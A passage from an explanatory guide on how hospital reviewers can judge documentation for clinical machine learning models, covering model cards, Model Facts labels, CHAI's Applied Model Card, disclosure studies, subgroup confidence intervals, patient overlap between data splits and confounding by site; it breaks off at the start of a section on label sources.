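The interval for the oldest patients includes 90%, so the model may be just as sensitive for them as for everyone else. It also includes 60%, at which the model would miss two cases in five. Detecting 16 of 20 cases fits a true sensitivity of 65% about as well as one of 90%. At 90%, the model would detect 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, and at 65% it would detect 16 or more about 12% of the time.

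The total includes the oldest patients, so a direct comparison should set them against the other 380. Sensitivity is 10.5 percentage points lower in the oldest patients, with a 95% interval from 32 points lower to 2 points higher by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. The card therefore doesn't establish whether sensitivity differs between the groups, and "no significant difference" would be a poor reason to use the model on 90-year-olds.

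More cases would resolve the uncertainty about the oldest group. If the model had detected 160 of 200 cases in that group, sensitivity would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to between 0.74 and 0.85. Fewer cases are enough to establish a large gap. The model detected 28 of 40 cases at Eastbrook (interval 0.55 to 0.82) and 152 of 160 at Northfield (interval 0.90 to 0.97). Even with only 40 cases at Eastbrook, chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

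Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so the size of a subgroup can mislead. A developer could truthfully report testing the model on 100 patients aged 85 or over, but at 20% prevalence only 20 of them would have pneumonia. Even if the model detected all 20 cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would go down to 0.84.

A card that reports results for many small subgroups will also produce false alarms. Suppose the model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten separate subgroups, with 20 cases in each. The chance that it detects 16 or fewer cases in at least one subgroup is about 76%. A reviewer who sees one low result among ten should ask for more data on that subgroup before concluding that the model fails there.

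### Why the training data get less space

Mitchell and colleagues say developers should ideally describe the training data in as much detail as the test data. But they accept that the training data may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. In that case they ask only for basic details of how groups are distributed in the data, plus anything else that might reveal bias.

The examples in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" set a low standard. The training data entry for the smile detector identifies the public dataset and the split used. The second example, a model that scores online comments for toxicity, uses a company's proprietary data. Its entry lists Wikipedia and the *New York Times* as sources of comments, identifies crowdworkers as the labelers, and defines "toxic". These details about the labels are useful, but the entry lacks the distribution of groups, which was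 supposed to be the minimum.

Mitchell and colleagues also kept the card short because they expected a datasheet or similar document to accompany it. That document would cover matters such as who labelled the data, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how often they agreed. If the developer supplies only the card, the reviewer does not learn how the data were labelled. Imanov and colleagues try to close this gap for clinical language models by requiring each card to link to datasheets for the model's training data. They also require confidence intervals for the main results. So far they have demonstrated the scheme only on synthetic medical notes.

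A well-chosen test set can show whether a model works on patients like a hospital's own more directly than a list of the hospitals that supplied the training records. This is probably the best defence of the card's priorities, but it assumes that the test set has enough cases in every important group. In the example above, the test could not settle whether the model works for patients over 85. A reviewer who learned that the training data included almost nobody of that age would have good reason to worry. Reviewers also need details of both datasets to check for leakage.

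Developers often omit basic information when nobody requires it. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models of all kinds. In July 2022, 39.6% of the site's 55,280 models had a card with any text in it. In a random sample of 378 of these cards, 57.7% had a section on training data, but 30.2% had the heading with nothing under it. Only 6.9% had a section on metrics. Few of these models were for clinical use, and the site has grown greatly since then, so the figures are mainly a warning that developers may leave voluntary templates incomplete.

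### The Model Facts label

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page label for clinicians who are about to act on a model's output. Their colleagues at Duke University had built a model to predict which patients would die in hospital, in order to start early conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

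The Duke team wrote a one-page fact sheet that warned against using its model to prioritise admissions to intensive care or to limit treatment. Such use would have been dangerous because the model learned from patients who had already received treatment, so a group that usually gets life-saving care can appear to be at low risk. An earlier model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) describes the fact sheet as the first formal attempt in health care to put such facts on one page.

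The Model Facts label has sections for:

- the model's name, location and version
- a summary
- how the model calculates its risk score
- validation and performance
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information, including links to publications

None of these specifically covers training data or labels. Most information about the data appears under validation and performance, where the developer specifies the target population and reports the model's performance in the local population. Sendak and colleagues also note that users may need to know the demographic make-up of the training and test data before a full publication is available.

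The label's best idea is its emphasis on local performance. Each new hospital that adopts the model needs its own label. Eastbrook's label for the Northfield model, for example, would show a sensitivity of 70% instead of the overall 90%. Sendak and colleagues compare these local figures to the local resistance data that doctors use when choosing an antibiotic.

Reviewers can also learn about the data from the warnings. The example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the label, clinicians should use the model only in settings where the team evaluated it, stop using it for a patient after the first episode of sepsis, and not use it in intensive care without further evaluation. A reviewer can infer which patients the evaluation did not cover, although the label includes no reasons for their absence.

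Sendak and colleagues did not mean the Model Facts label to be comprehensive, and they wanted others to test and criticise it before anyone adopted it. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) reports that Duke's health innovation institute makes a Model Facts sheet for each of its machine learning projects. One page is about right for a doctor at the bedside, but a committee that has to judge the data will also need the linked publications.

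### The Applied Model Card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems, technology companies and others, has a longer form for buyers. CHAI showed a draft in October 2024 and released it openly on 9 January 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. The documentation in CHAI (2024) is version 0.1, and in late 2026 CHAI's *Applied Model Card* still described the current release as a draft. Developers can now fill in the card online, and CHAI publishes the completed cards in a public registry. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft standard for exchanging information about AI between health IT systems, uses a version 0.1 card as an example.

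The card covers a complete AI product for a particular medical use. CHAI matched many of its fields to the source attributes that US health-record certification required. The fields that concern data are listed below.

| Field | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| Input data source | Where the data that the product needs in use come from |
| Output and input data type | Whether the data are records, images or something else, and whether they are real or synthetic. Which personal characteristics the model uses |
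| Development data characterisation | Who was eligible for the training data, how representative they are, and how well they match the intended setting |
| Bias mitigation approaches | How the developer tried to make the output fair |
| Testing data description | The data behind each reported result |
| Test type | Internal, external, local or prospective |
| Validation process and justification | How the developer tested the product, and which groups it did and did not consider |

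The instructions on representativeness cover race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and assessments of health status, but no instruction covers how people or software made the labels, what the reference standard was or how many patients the training data include. A developer could follow every instruction and still omit most of what a Healthsheet contains about labels.

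CHAI calls a test internal if its data come from the same population as the training data, and external if they come from a different one. The Northfield test is internal. A local test uses data from the same health system or institution, but CHAI doesn't specify whether that means the developer's or the buyer's. A prospective test is done before real-world use. A test could be both external and prospective, so a single word in this field may not be enough.

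#### A completed card

CHAI includes a completed example card, which it notes was still under review. The card describes a product from the company Aidoc that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and alerts doctors to suspected cases. Aidoc tested it on 220 scans from five US sites. Sensitivity was 96.15%, with a 95% interval of 90.44% to 98.94%, and specificity was 94.83%, with an interval of 89.08% to 98.08%.

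The card omits the counts, but a reviewer can reconstruct them. The percentages fit a product that correctly classified 100 of 104 scans with bleeding and 110 of 116 scans without it. By those counts, it missed only four scans with bleeding, and each site contributed about 21 scans with bleeding on average.

In its fairness analysis, Aidoc found no statistically significant interaction between performance and age, gender or location. It concluded that performance "did not meaningfully interact" with them, and entered "None" under known biases. But with only four misses to divide among the groups, a statistical test could have detected only a very large difference in sensitivity. The data are compatible with equal performance, but also with a gap that would matter to patients at one of the sites. The card has no separate results for each group, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

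Aidoc reports 49.8% men and 50.2% women, but 220 people cannot produce those percentages, because 109 men would be 49.5% and 110 would be 50%. Perhaps one patient had two scans, or one record didn't list the patient's sex. The discrepancy is trivial here, but in another dataset the same check could reveal that many scans came from a few people.

In the test type field, Aidoc wrote that the study was retrospective, blinded and multicentre, none of which is among the form's four types. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card whether the five test sites had also supplied training data, although it links to the FDA's summary for details of the method.

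According to the training data entry, Aidoc used more than 10,000 scans to train, tune and validate the model. The scans date from 2015 to 2022, with most from the last two years, and come from urban and rural sites, academic centres and community hospitals. People labelled the training images by hand, but Aidoc does not state their qualifications or how often they agreed. It also does not state how many scans came from each type of site, so rural sites could have supplied half of them or only a few.

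The card appears to omit some information because Aidoc chose not to publish it, and some because Aidoc does not have it. Aidoc describes the exact size of its training datasets as proprietary and the names of its partner sites as confidential, but it presumably knows both. It describes the racial distribution of the test patients as unavailable, and explains elsewhere that some demographic information is not accessible to the company.

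### How much developers disclose

The Aidoc card is fairly complete compared with what reviewers can usually get. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed count of what such documents report. In March 2021 the team collected the "model briefs", documents written for users, for the 12 most widely adopted predictive models from Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records to hospitals.

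Lu and colleagues combined 15 sets of reporting guidelines, including the model card and the Model Facts label, into 220 separate items. Four reviewers checked each brief for each item, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The median brief contained 39% of the applicable items, and the range was 31% to 47%. The median understates how complete the briefs were, because the guidelines included 28 different performance measures, many of them nearly redundant. Without those measures, the median was 43%.

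All 12 briefs for Epic models defined the model's output, described the dataset in some way and explained the intended use. None gave confidence intervals or any other measure of uncertainty for its performance figures. Four described a test on external data, and one stated how much data was missing. Four gave results by subgroup, so in most cases a hospital could not learn from the brief whether the model worked equally well for men and women.

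The reviewers gave Epic the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true figures may be lower. For example, they accepted advice to contact a support representative as a description of how to test a model in a new setting. After reading a preprint of the study, Epic's data scientists added confidence intervals to the briefs and explained how they had filled in missing values. This shows that at least some of the missing information was easy to supply.

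*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what companies tell the public about 14 radiology products. All had the CE mark required for sale in the European Union and were in a medium-to-high risk class. In January 2023, the researchers searched company websites, open-access papers with a company co-author, an independent catalogue of radiology products and the EU's device database. They scored each product on 55 questions, giving half a point for a partial answer. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

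The table compares the two studies on some questions about data. Their criteria were not identical, and the figures for the radiology products include partial answers.

| Information | Epic model briefs, 2021 | CE-marked radiology products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 12 of 12 | 5 of 14 |
| Characteristics of the people in the data | 6 of 12 | 3 of 14 |
| How people made the labels | 3 of 11 | 3 of 14 |
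| How the developer handled missing values | 6 of 12 | 2 of 14 |
| Results by subgroup | 4 of 12 | 5 of 14 |

Seven of the 14 radiology products had no public information about training data. Five of the 14 had subgroup results, but only partial ones. The company behind Vara, a breast screening product, reported performance by screening site, make of machine and breast density, but not by ethnicity.

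A few companies published caveats that help reviewers. The makers of Transpara, another breast screening product, noted that Western populations were overrepresented in its training data and suggested this as a reason for its lower performance in an Asian setting. Vara's makers warned that older women might be underrepresented because the company had excluded women without follow-up data. A hospital in Asia, or one with many older patients, could act on the relevant caveat.

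Products with open-access papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, while the four without any scored 11.8% or less. So most of the public information about these products was in scientific papers, and a reviewer who read only the company's website would have missed it. One person did all the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each website, so they may have missed some information. Fehr and colleagues point out that a busy reader would probably not search for longer than that.

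Public summaries from the FDA have similar gaps. In 2025, researchers scored 1,012 of them, for AI devices authorised up to December 2024, on 17 categories of information about the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. It rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no assessment of bias for 91.3% of the devices it covered. The existing assessments focused mainly on sex and age, and often left out ethnicity, body mass index and skin tone.

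Independent tests can make up for some of this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. It measured the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The pooled result was 0.79 for Epic's deterioration model and 0.65 for its sepsis model. Results varied too much between studies for any single figure to be a safe guide for a particular hospital, which supports including local results on a label.

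Most products have no such body of evidence. HealthDay reported in August 2026 that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of FDA-cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial.

#### Not published, or not known

All these completeness scores count missing information the same way, whatever the reason it is missing. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have told regulators or customers more than it published, which is also true of the FDA's summaries. But the company may not know the patients' ethnicity either, if the hospitals that supplied the images removed it first.

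The reviewer needs to find out whether the developer is withholding the information or never had it, because the remedies differ. If the developer is withholding it, a hospital can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement, or refuse to buy the model without it. If the developer never had it, the hospital could ask whether the sites that supplied the data still hold it, or run the model on its own past patients, whose ethnicity it may have recorded. For that test, it would need enough patients with the disease in each group to avoid another result like 16 out of 20.

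Developers could make missing information much easier to interpret by writing "known but confidential" or "never collected" instead of leaving a blank. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that if developers considered a risk but could not determine its size, they should say so.

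## Answering questions about who is in the data and how records are grouped

Even a complete datasheet or model card rarely states the conclusion a hospital needs, so the reviewer has to work it out from the counts and descriptions provided. For questions about the data's composition, a few lines of arithmetic are often enough, and in doing them the reviewer can also see which missing number to request.

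### Do the patients resemble ours?

Reviewers should be able to find out who is in the data from a datasheet's description of the sample, a Healthsheet's inclusion criteria, or a model card's evaluation data section. They need the eligibility rules, the sites, the type of care, and the prevalence of the disease in the test data. Site names alone do not help most readers much, though a doctor who knows a particular neonatal unit can infer a lot about its X-rays from its name. An expert interviewed by Rostamzadeh and colleagues pointed out that some hospitals require referrals, while others are teaching or general hospitals.

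Prevalence allows the most useful calculation. Suppose a company reports a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 from a test in which 30% of patients had the disease. The hospital expects 3%. For every 10,000 patients, the results would be:

| | 30% prevalence | 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 3,000 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 2,550 | 255 |
| False alarms | 700 | 970 |
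| Positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Missed cases among patients not flagged | 450 of 6,750 (6.7%) | 45 of 8,775 (0.5%) |

An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 8.5 here. At 3% prevalence, the odds are 3 to 97 before the alarm and about 26 to 97 after it.

At this hospital, only about one alarm in five would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm just moves a scan up the radiologist's queue, but not if it starts a treatment. The absence of an alarm, however, would be correct more often than in the company's test.

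The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the new hospital, but they may change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia. They tested it there and on images from Indiana, where 1.0% were positive, and set the threshold at each site to catch at least 95% of cases. The positive predictive value was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.1% in Indiana. Specificity also fell, from 0.43 to 0.09, but the lower prevalence explains most of the drop in predictive value. If specificity had stayed at 0.43, the predictive value in Indiana would have been about 1.7%.

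If the developer does not give the prevalence, the hospital should request the number of patients with and without the disease at each test site, and ask whether the developer took consecutive patients or selected them. The hospital has to calculate its own prevalence from its records. Documentation can show whether a group was eligible for the test. If the developer excluded children, for example, the test provides no evidence about how the model performs on them. Even if the documented patients closely match the hospital's, the model may still not work there, because patients can differ in ways that nobody recorded.

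### Missing values and empty combinations

Counts by age, sex or ethnicity include only patients with those details on record. Zech and colleagues give the proportion of women in the Indiana data as 57.3%, but according to a note under their table of patient characteristics, sex was available for only 1,122 of the 3,807 images. Of those, 643 were of women. The true proportion could be anywhere from 17%, if all the other images were of men, to 87%, if they were all of women. A reviewer can calculate this range for any field by counting all the missing records as outside the group, then counting them all as inside it.

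The datasheet has a question about what information is missing and why. The reasons determine what a developer can do about the gaps. Imanov and colleagues distinguish structural missingness, where a field does not exist in a given setting, from incidental missingness, where the field exists but nobody filled it in. An outpatient clinic has no ventilator settings to record, so estimating them would make no sense. If a nurse forgot to enter a patient's weight, an estimate could be reasonable.

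A missing value can also carry information about the patient. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so having a result at all suggests that a doctor was concerned. A model can learn this ordering habit instead of the patient's physiology, and may then do badly at a hospital that tests everyone. A reviewer should therefore ask for the proportion of values missing among patients with and without the disease, and in each subgroup.

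Ethnicity is blank for every Eastbrook patient in the Northfield dataset, so a developer who reports sensitivity by ethnicity has to leave them all out. The results would then average 95%, the teaching hospital's figure, and look better than the overall 90%. They would be correct but would not apply to Eastbrook, where sensitivity was 70%.

Totals for single attributes can also hide combinations with no patients in them. Alderman and colleagues warn that a group can disappear from view when creators do not consider how attributes such as age and gender intersect. Suppose the Northfield datasheet gives 2,000 patients from Eastbrook and 1,500 patients aged 80 or over. Both of these datasets would match:

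| | Northfield | Eastbrook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, aged 80 or over | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Dataset A, under 80 | 7,100 | 1,400 | 8,500 |
| Dataset B, aged 80 or over | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Dataset B, under 80 | 6,500 | 2,000 | 8,500 |

If a dataset of *N* patients has *a* patients in one group and *b* in another, the number in both groups is at least *a* + *b* − *N* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Here it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,500, so a reviewer can't tell from the totals whether the dataset includes any 80-year-olds from Eastbrook.

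No developer can include enough patients in every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, six age bands, six ethnic groups and two hospitals make 144 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 patients has an average of about seven in each. At 20% prevalence, one or two of those seven would have pneumonia. A reviewer can more realistically choose the two or three combinations that matter most at their hospital and request counts for those, separately for training and test data and for patients with and without the disease. Where a small count could identify someone, the developer could write "fewer than 10", which is still more informative than a total.

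### Are one patient's records on both sides of the split?

The relevant datasheet question covers recommended splits and the reasons for them. The datasheet for clinical text by Imanov and colleagues is more exact, because developers must name and justify the unit they split by. The accompanying provenance log has a field for the result of a leakage check.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, five from each of 2,000 patients. The developer assigns each image at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. All five of a patient's images end up in training with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. All five end up in testing with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Otherwise the patient is in both parts:

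1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.672

So about 67% of patients have images in both the training and test sets. A test image avoids this overlap only if the patient's other four images are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test image therefore comes from a patient who also appears in the training set.

| Images per patient | Patients in both parts | Test images whose patient is also in training |
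|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 13 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A reviewer can sometimes detect this overlap from the documents alone by adding up the patients in each part. With the random split above, training would include about 1,999 patients and testing about 1,345. The total is 3,344, but the dataset has only 2,000 patients, so about 1,344 are in both parts. If the developer gives only the number of images, the reviewer should ask for the number of patients in each part and the number in both, which should be zero.

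#### How much overlap raises the score

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of patient overlap in a public collection of 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. They trained four neural networks twice, first with all of a patient's slices in the same fifth of the data, then with a patient's slices allowed in different fifths. The number of slices of each tumour type in each fifth was the same in both versions. In the second version, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fifth.

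Splitting the data by slice rather than by patient raised balanced accuracy, the average proportion correct across the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. The networks already scored between 92% and 95% with patients kept apart, so this increase removed more than half of each network's apparent errors. Having the same patients in the training and test sets also made the networks' confidence scores look more reliable than they were on new patients.

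Other studies found much larger effects. Yağış and colleagues found that splitting brain scan slices at random inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets, according to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). In pathology, where developers cut each slide into small tiles, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an increase of up to 41 percentage points. Overlap probably inflates scores most when the disease is hard to see, since recognising the patient then helps more. Because the effect varies, a reviewer who finds overlap cannot correct the score by subtracting a standard amount.

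It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from recognising individual patients. Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from different patients. With one network, the test patients' own slices raised balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one part of the data and by only 0.2 points in another. Slices from the same person also share a scanner and a tumour location, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these from recognition of the patient. The cause matters little for a hospital, because a model will have none of these advantages with new patients.

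#### Less obvious overlap

Related records are sometimes easy to miss. For example, a random split can put an image of a patient's left eye in the training set and one of the right eye in the test set. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) groups dental images by patient because many people contributed more than one tooth. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) notes that even a split by date can put a patient in both sets if they return later. In leukaemia research, results on one set of blood cell images were modest in the original competition but near-perfect afterwards. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that this may be partly because later researchers split the data by image.

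Some developers do not document a separate test set. Half of the cancer imaging studies in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* described at most two subsets of their data, so their results may come from data used for tuning or even training.

A split by patient reliably prevents overlap only if each patient has a single code. In the brain tumour collection, some codes differ only in a letter at the end, and ignoring those letters would merge 42 of the codes into 18. If the merged codes belonged to the same people, the split by patient would have had overlap. The dataset's creator advised Li and Oluwadare to treat all 233 codes as different people, but the original scanner files that could have confirmed this were unavailable.

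Patient codes can also disappear when someone republishes a dataset. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle that includes many of the same brain scans without their codes. They matched the images to the originals and recovered codes for only 201 of the 1,600 test images, but 192 of those (95.5%) came from patients also in the training data.

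When nobody can recover patient identifiers, developers can at least group similar images together, as *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) did for sources that lacked them. This grouping may miss images of the same patient that look quite different, so the study also repeated an analysis without the test cases most similar to any training image.

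If a developer clearly states that it split the data by patient, and the patient counts add up, that is enough for a first review. To confirm the split, someone has to compare the patient codes in the two parts. An auditor can do that without seeing any images, so patient privacy is a weak reason to refuse to share the codes.

### How much independent evidence is there?

Five X-rays of one patient provide less evidence than X-rays of five patients, because a model that misses a faint pneumonia on one image will probably miss it on the same patient's next image. In a Healthsheet, the relevant field is the number of patients. Alderman and colleagues also recommend that dataset creators explain how to tell individuals apart when some have several records.

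The design effect measures how much the repetition costs. With m images per patient, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results for images of the same patient. If ρ is 0, those results are no more alike than results for different patients, and if it is 1, they are always the same. The effective sample is the number of images divided by the design effect, which gives the number of unrelated images that would be equally informative.

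For 10,000 images, five per patient, with ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 3.4, or about 2,900. If ρ were 0, it would be 10,000, and if ρ were 1, it would be 2,000, the number of patients.

This makes confidence intervals wider. With 360 of 400 cases detected, each in a different patient, the 95% interval for sensitivity was 0.87 to 0.93. If the 400 cases were instead images of 80 patients, five each, and ρ were again 0.6, the effective sample size would be about 118 and the interval would be 0.83 to 0.94. A developer who calculated the interval from the number of images would overstate the precision of the sensitivity estimate, even with correct arithmetic.

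The effect can be much greater in real data. In the Boston chest X-ray test set, with about 11 studies per patient, ρ = 0.6 would reduce the 3,269 studies to an effective sample of about 460. The true figure would be lower, because the formula assumes that every patient contributes equally, but some hospital patients have far more images than others.

Reviewers are unlikely to find ρ in a document, since it depends on the model's errors as well as on the patients. Without it, they can use the number of patients as a cautious estimate of the sample size. It is better to request confidence intervals that account for the grouping. To calculate theirs, Li and Oluwadare drew patients at random with replacement, kept all the slices from each patient drawn, and recalculated the results. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. For one network,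 the 4.3-point increase from overlap had an interval of 2.4 to 6.7 points.

The patient-cluster bootstrap requires a list of the model's predictions, the correct labels and the patient codes, but no images. A company could run it in minutes, or give the list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

### Does the site stand in for the disease?

If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones, a model can score well by recognising the hospital, a problem called confounding by site. To check for it, a reviewer needs the number of patients with and without the disease at each site, and ideally for each department and make of machine. Developers often give the number of patients per site and the overall prevalence, but a reviewer can't work out from these how many cases came from each site.

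#### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained one of their models on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data. No patient had images in both the training and test data, so patient overlap could not explain the results.

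The results in the table are probabilities of ranking an image with pneumonia above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.931 |
| The same model | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The same model | NIH only | 0.733 |
| The same model | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital, without looking at the image | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.861 |

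The model did much better on the combined data than at either hospital alone. In the combined test, many of the comparisons are between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to get those right. The model did no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital alone, so the combined score of 0.931 was misleading even before the drop to 0.815 in Indiana that Zech and colleagues emphasise.

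A reviewer could have predicted the problem from a table of counts. Of all the images with pneumonia, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the images without it. For two sites, the score from ranking by hospital alone is:

(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) ÷ 2 = 0.857

This is close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues found in the test data. A result near 0.5 would mean that knowing the hospital barely helps predict the label. If it is well above 0.5, the reviewer should disregard the combined score and ask for each site's results separately.

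To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the model scored 0.739 on their combined data and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was set to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the combined score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the model used the difference in prevalence. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

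A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in the images only after inspecting them by hand, so no document they had written before then could have mentioned it.

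#### The COVID-19 image collections

In 2020, many researchers trained COVID-19 detection models on images they had not collected and knew little about. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for studies of such models based on chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 records, screened them for relevance and quality, and examined the remaining 61 papers in detail. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. The journal version (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

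Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison patients from a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. Their COVID-19 patients were adults. The data therefore included few or no children with COVID-19 and few or no adults with another kind of pneumonia, so a model could succeed by distinguishing children from adults. A table of age by diagnosis would have made this obvious, but separate totals for age and diagnosis would not have revealed it.

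The origin of the images also revealed the diagnosis. Roberts and colleagues cite a team that removed the lungs from the images and could still tell which collection each one came from, with scores from 0.92 to almost 1.00 on the scale used in the table above. The team scored 0.68 for diagnosing COVID-19 from images without lungs.

Researchers also combined existing collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The creators of one such dataset did not realise that one of its components already contained another. In another case, researchers reported a test on external data without knowing that it included both datasets they had trained on. A datasheet that listed every source would have let a reviewer find both mistakes by comparing names.

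Of the 37 deep learning papers among the 61, 26 did not report demographics for each part of the data split, which a reviewer would have needed. The urgency of the pandemic may excuse some of these omissions, but they also occur in other research. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed models for a disease around dental implants, and none of its included studies gave patient characteristics for each part of the data.

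#### Recent evidence

Vangala and colleagues found the same kind of confounding in the Kaggle collection of brain scans, where scans with tumours came from a different source than scans without them. They trained a simple program on properties of the image files, such as size and dimensions, but not on the images themselves. It distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best of nine neural networks scored 0.989, and a widely used one scored 0.967.

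The networks received only resized images, so they could not have used the file properties directly. This test cannot show whether their high scores reflect learned features of tumours, because a model that had learned only where the files came from could score almost as well.

Of the 1,600 test images, 460 had a near-copy in the training data. Removing those 460 images did not change the best network's score of 0.950 on the harder task of also naming the tumour type. A developer could truthfully report that deduplication had not changed the result, even though the confounding by source remained. The collection's page listed its three sources, so a careful reader could have predicted the overlap with other collections built from the same material. Vangala and colleagues found that 83% of one of those sources was inside the collection, although researchers treat the two as independent.

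If a reviewer can get the files, a test of file properties takes minutes and seems worth doing. Even if the simple program does poorly, the clinical model may take other shortcuts, and a good result does not prove that it takes any. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about large models for pathology slides. In a study of 20 such models with data from 34 medical centres, several produced representations of slides that depended more on the centre than on the biology. Yet in another experiment, removing most of the information about the hospital from one model lowered its disease-detection score only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of its performance evidently did not depend on recognising the hospital.

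The most direct test is to leave a whole site out of training and test on it. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) does this with scanners, treating each in turn as unseen. The developer of the Northfield model has only two hospitals, but it could train on each and test on the other. A reviewer should request these results whenever the counts by site are missing or uneven.

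A score may be lower at a new site because the patients there are less ill, the disease is harder to see, or the site defines the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted a study as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore have come from the labels rather than the patients.

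## Answering questions about how the labels were made

The number of pneumonia cases in a dataset depends on both the patients and who or what decided which of them had pneumonia. Once reviewers know whose records a dataset holds, they need to find out what a positive label means, how often it is wrong, and how those errors affect the reported results.

### Where clinical labels come from

Most clinical labels have one of six sources.

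| Source | What the label records | How it can mislead | What the document should include |
|---|---|---|---|
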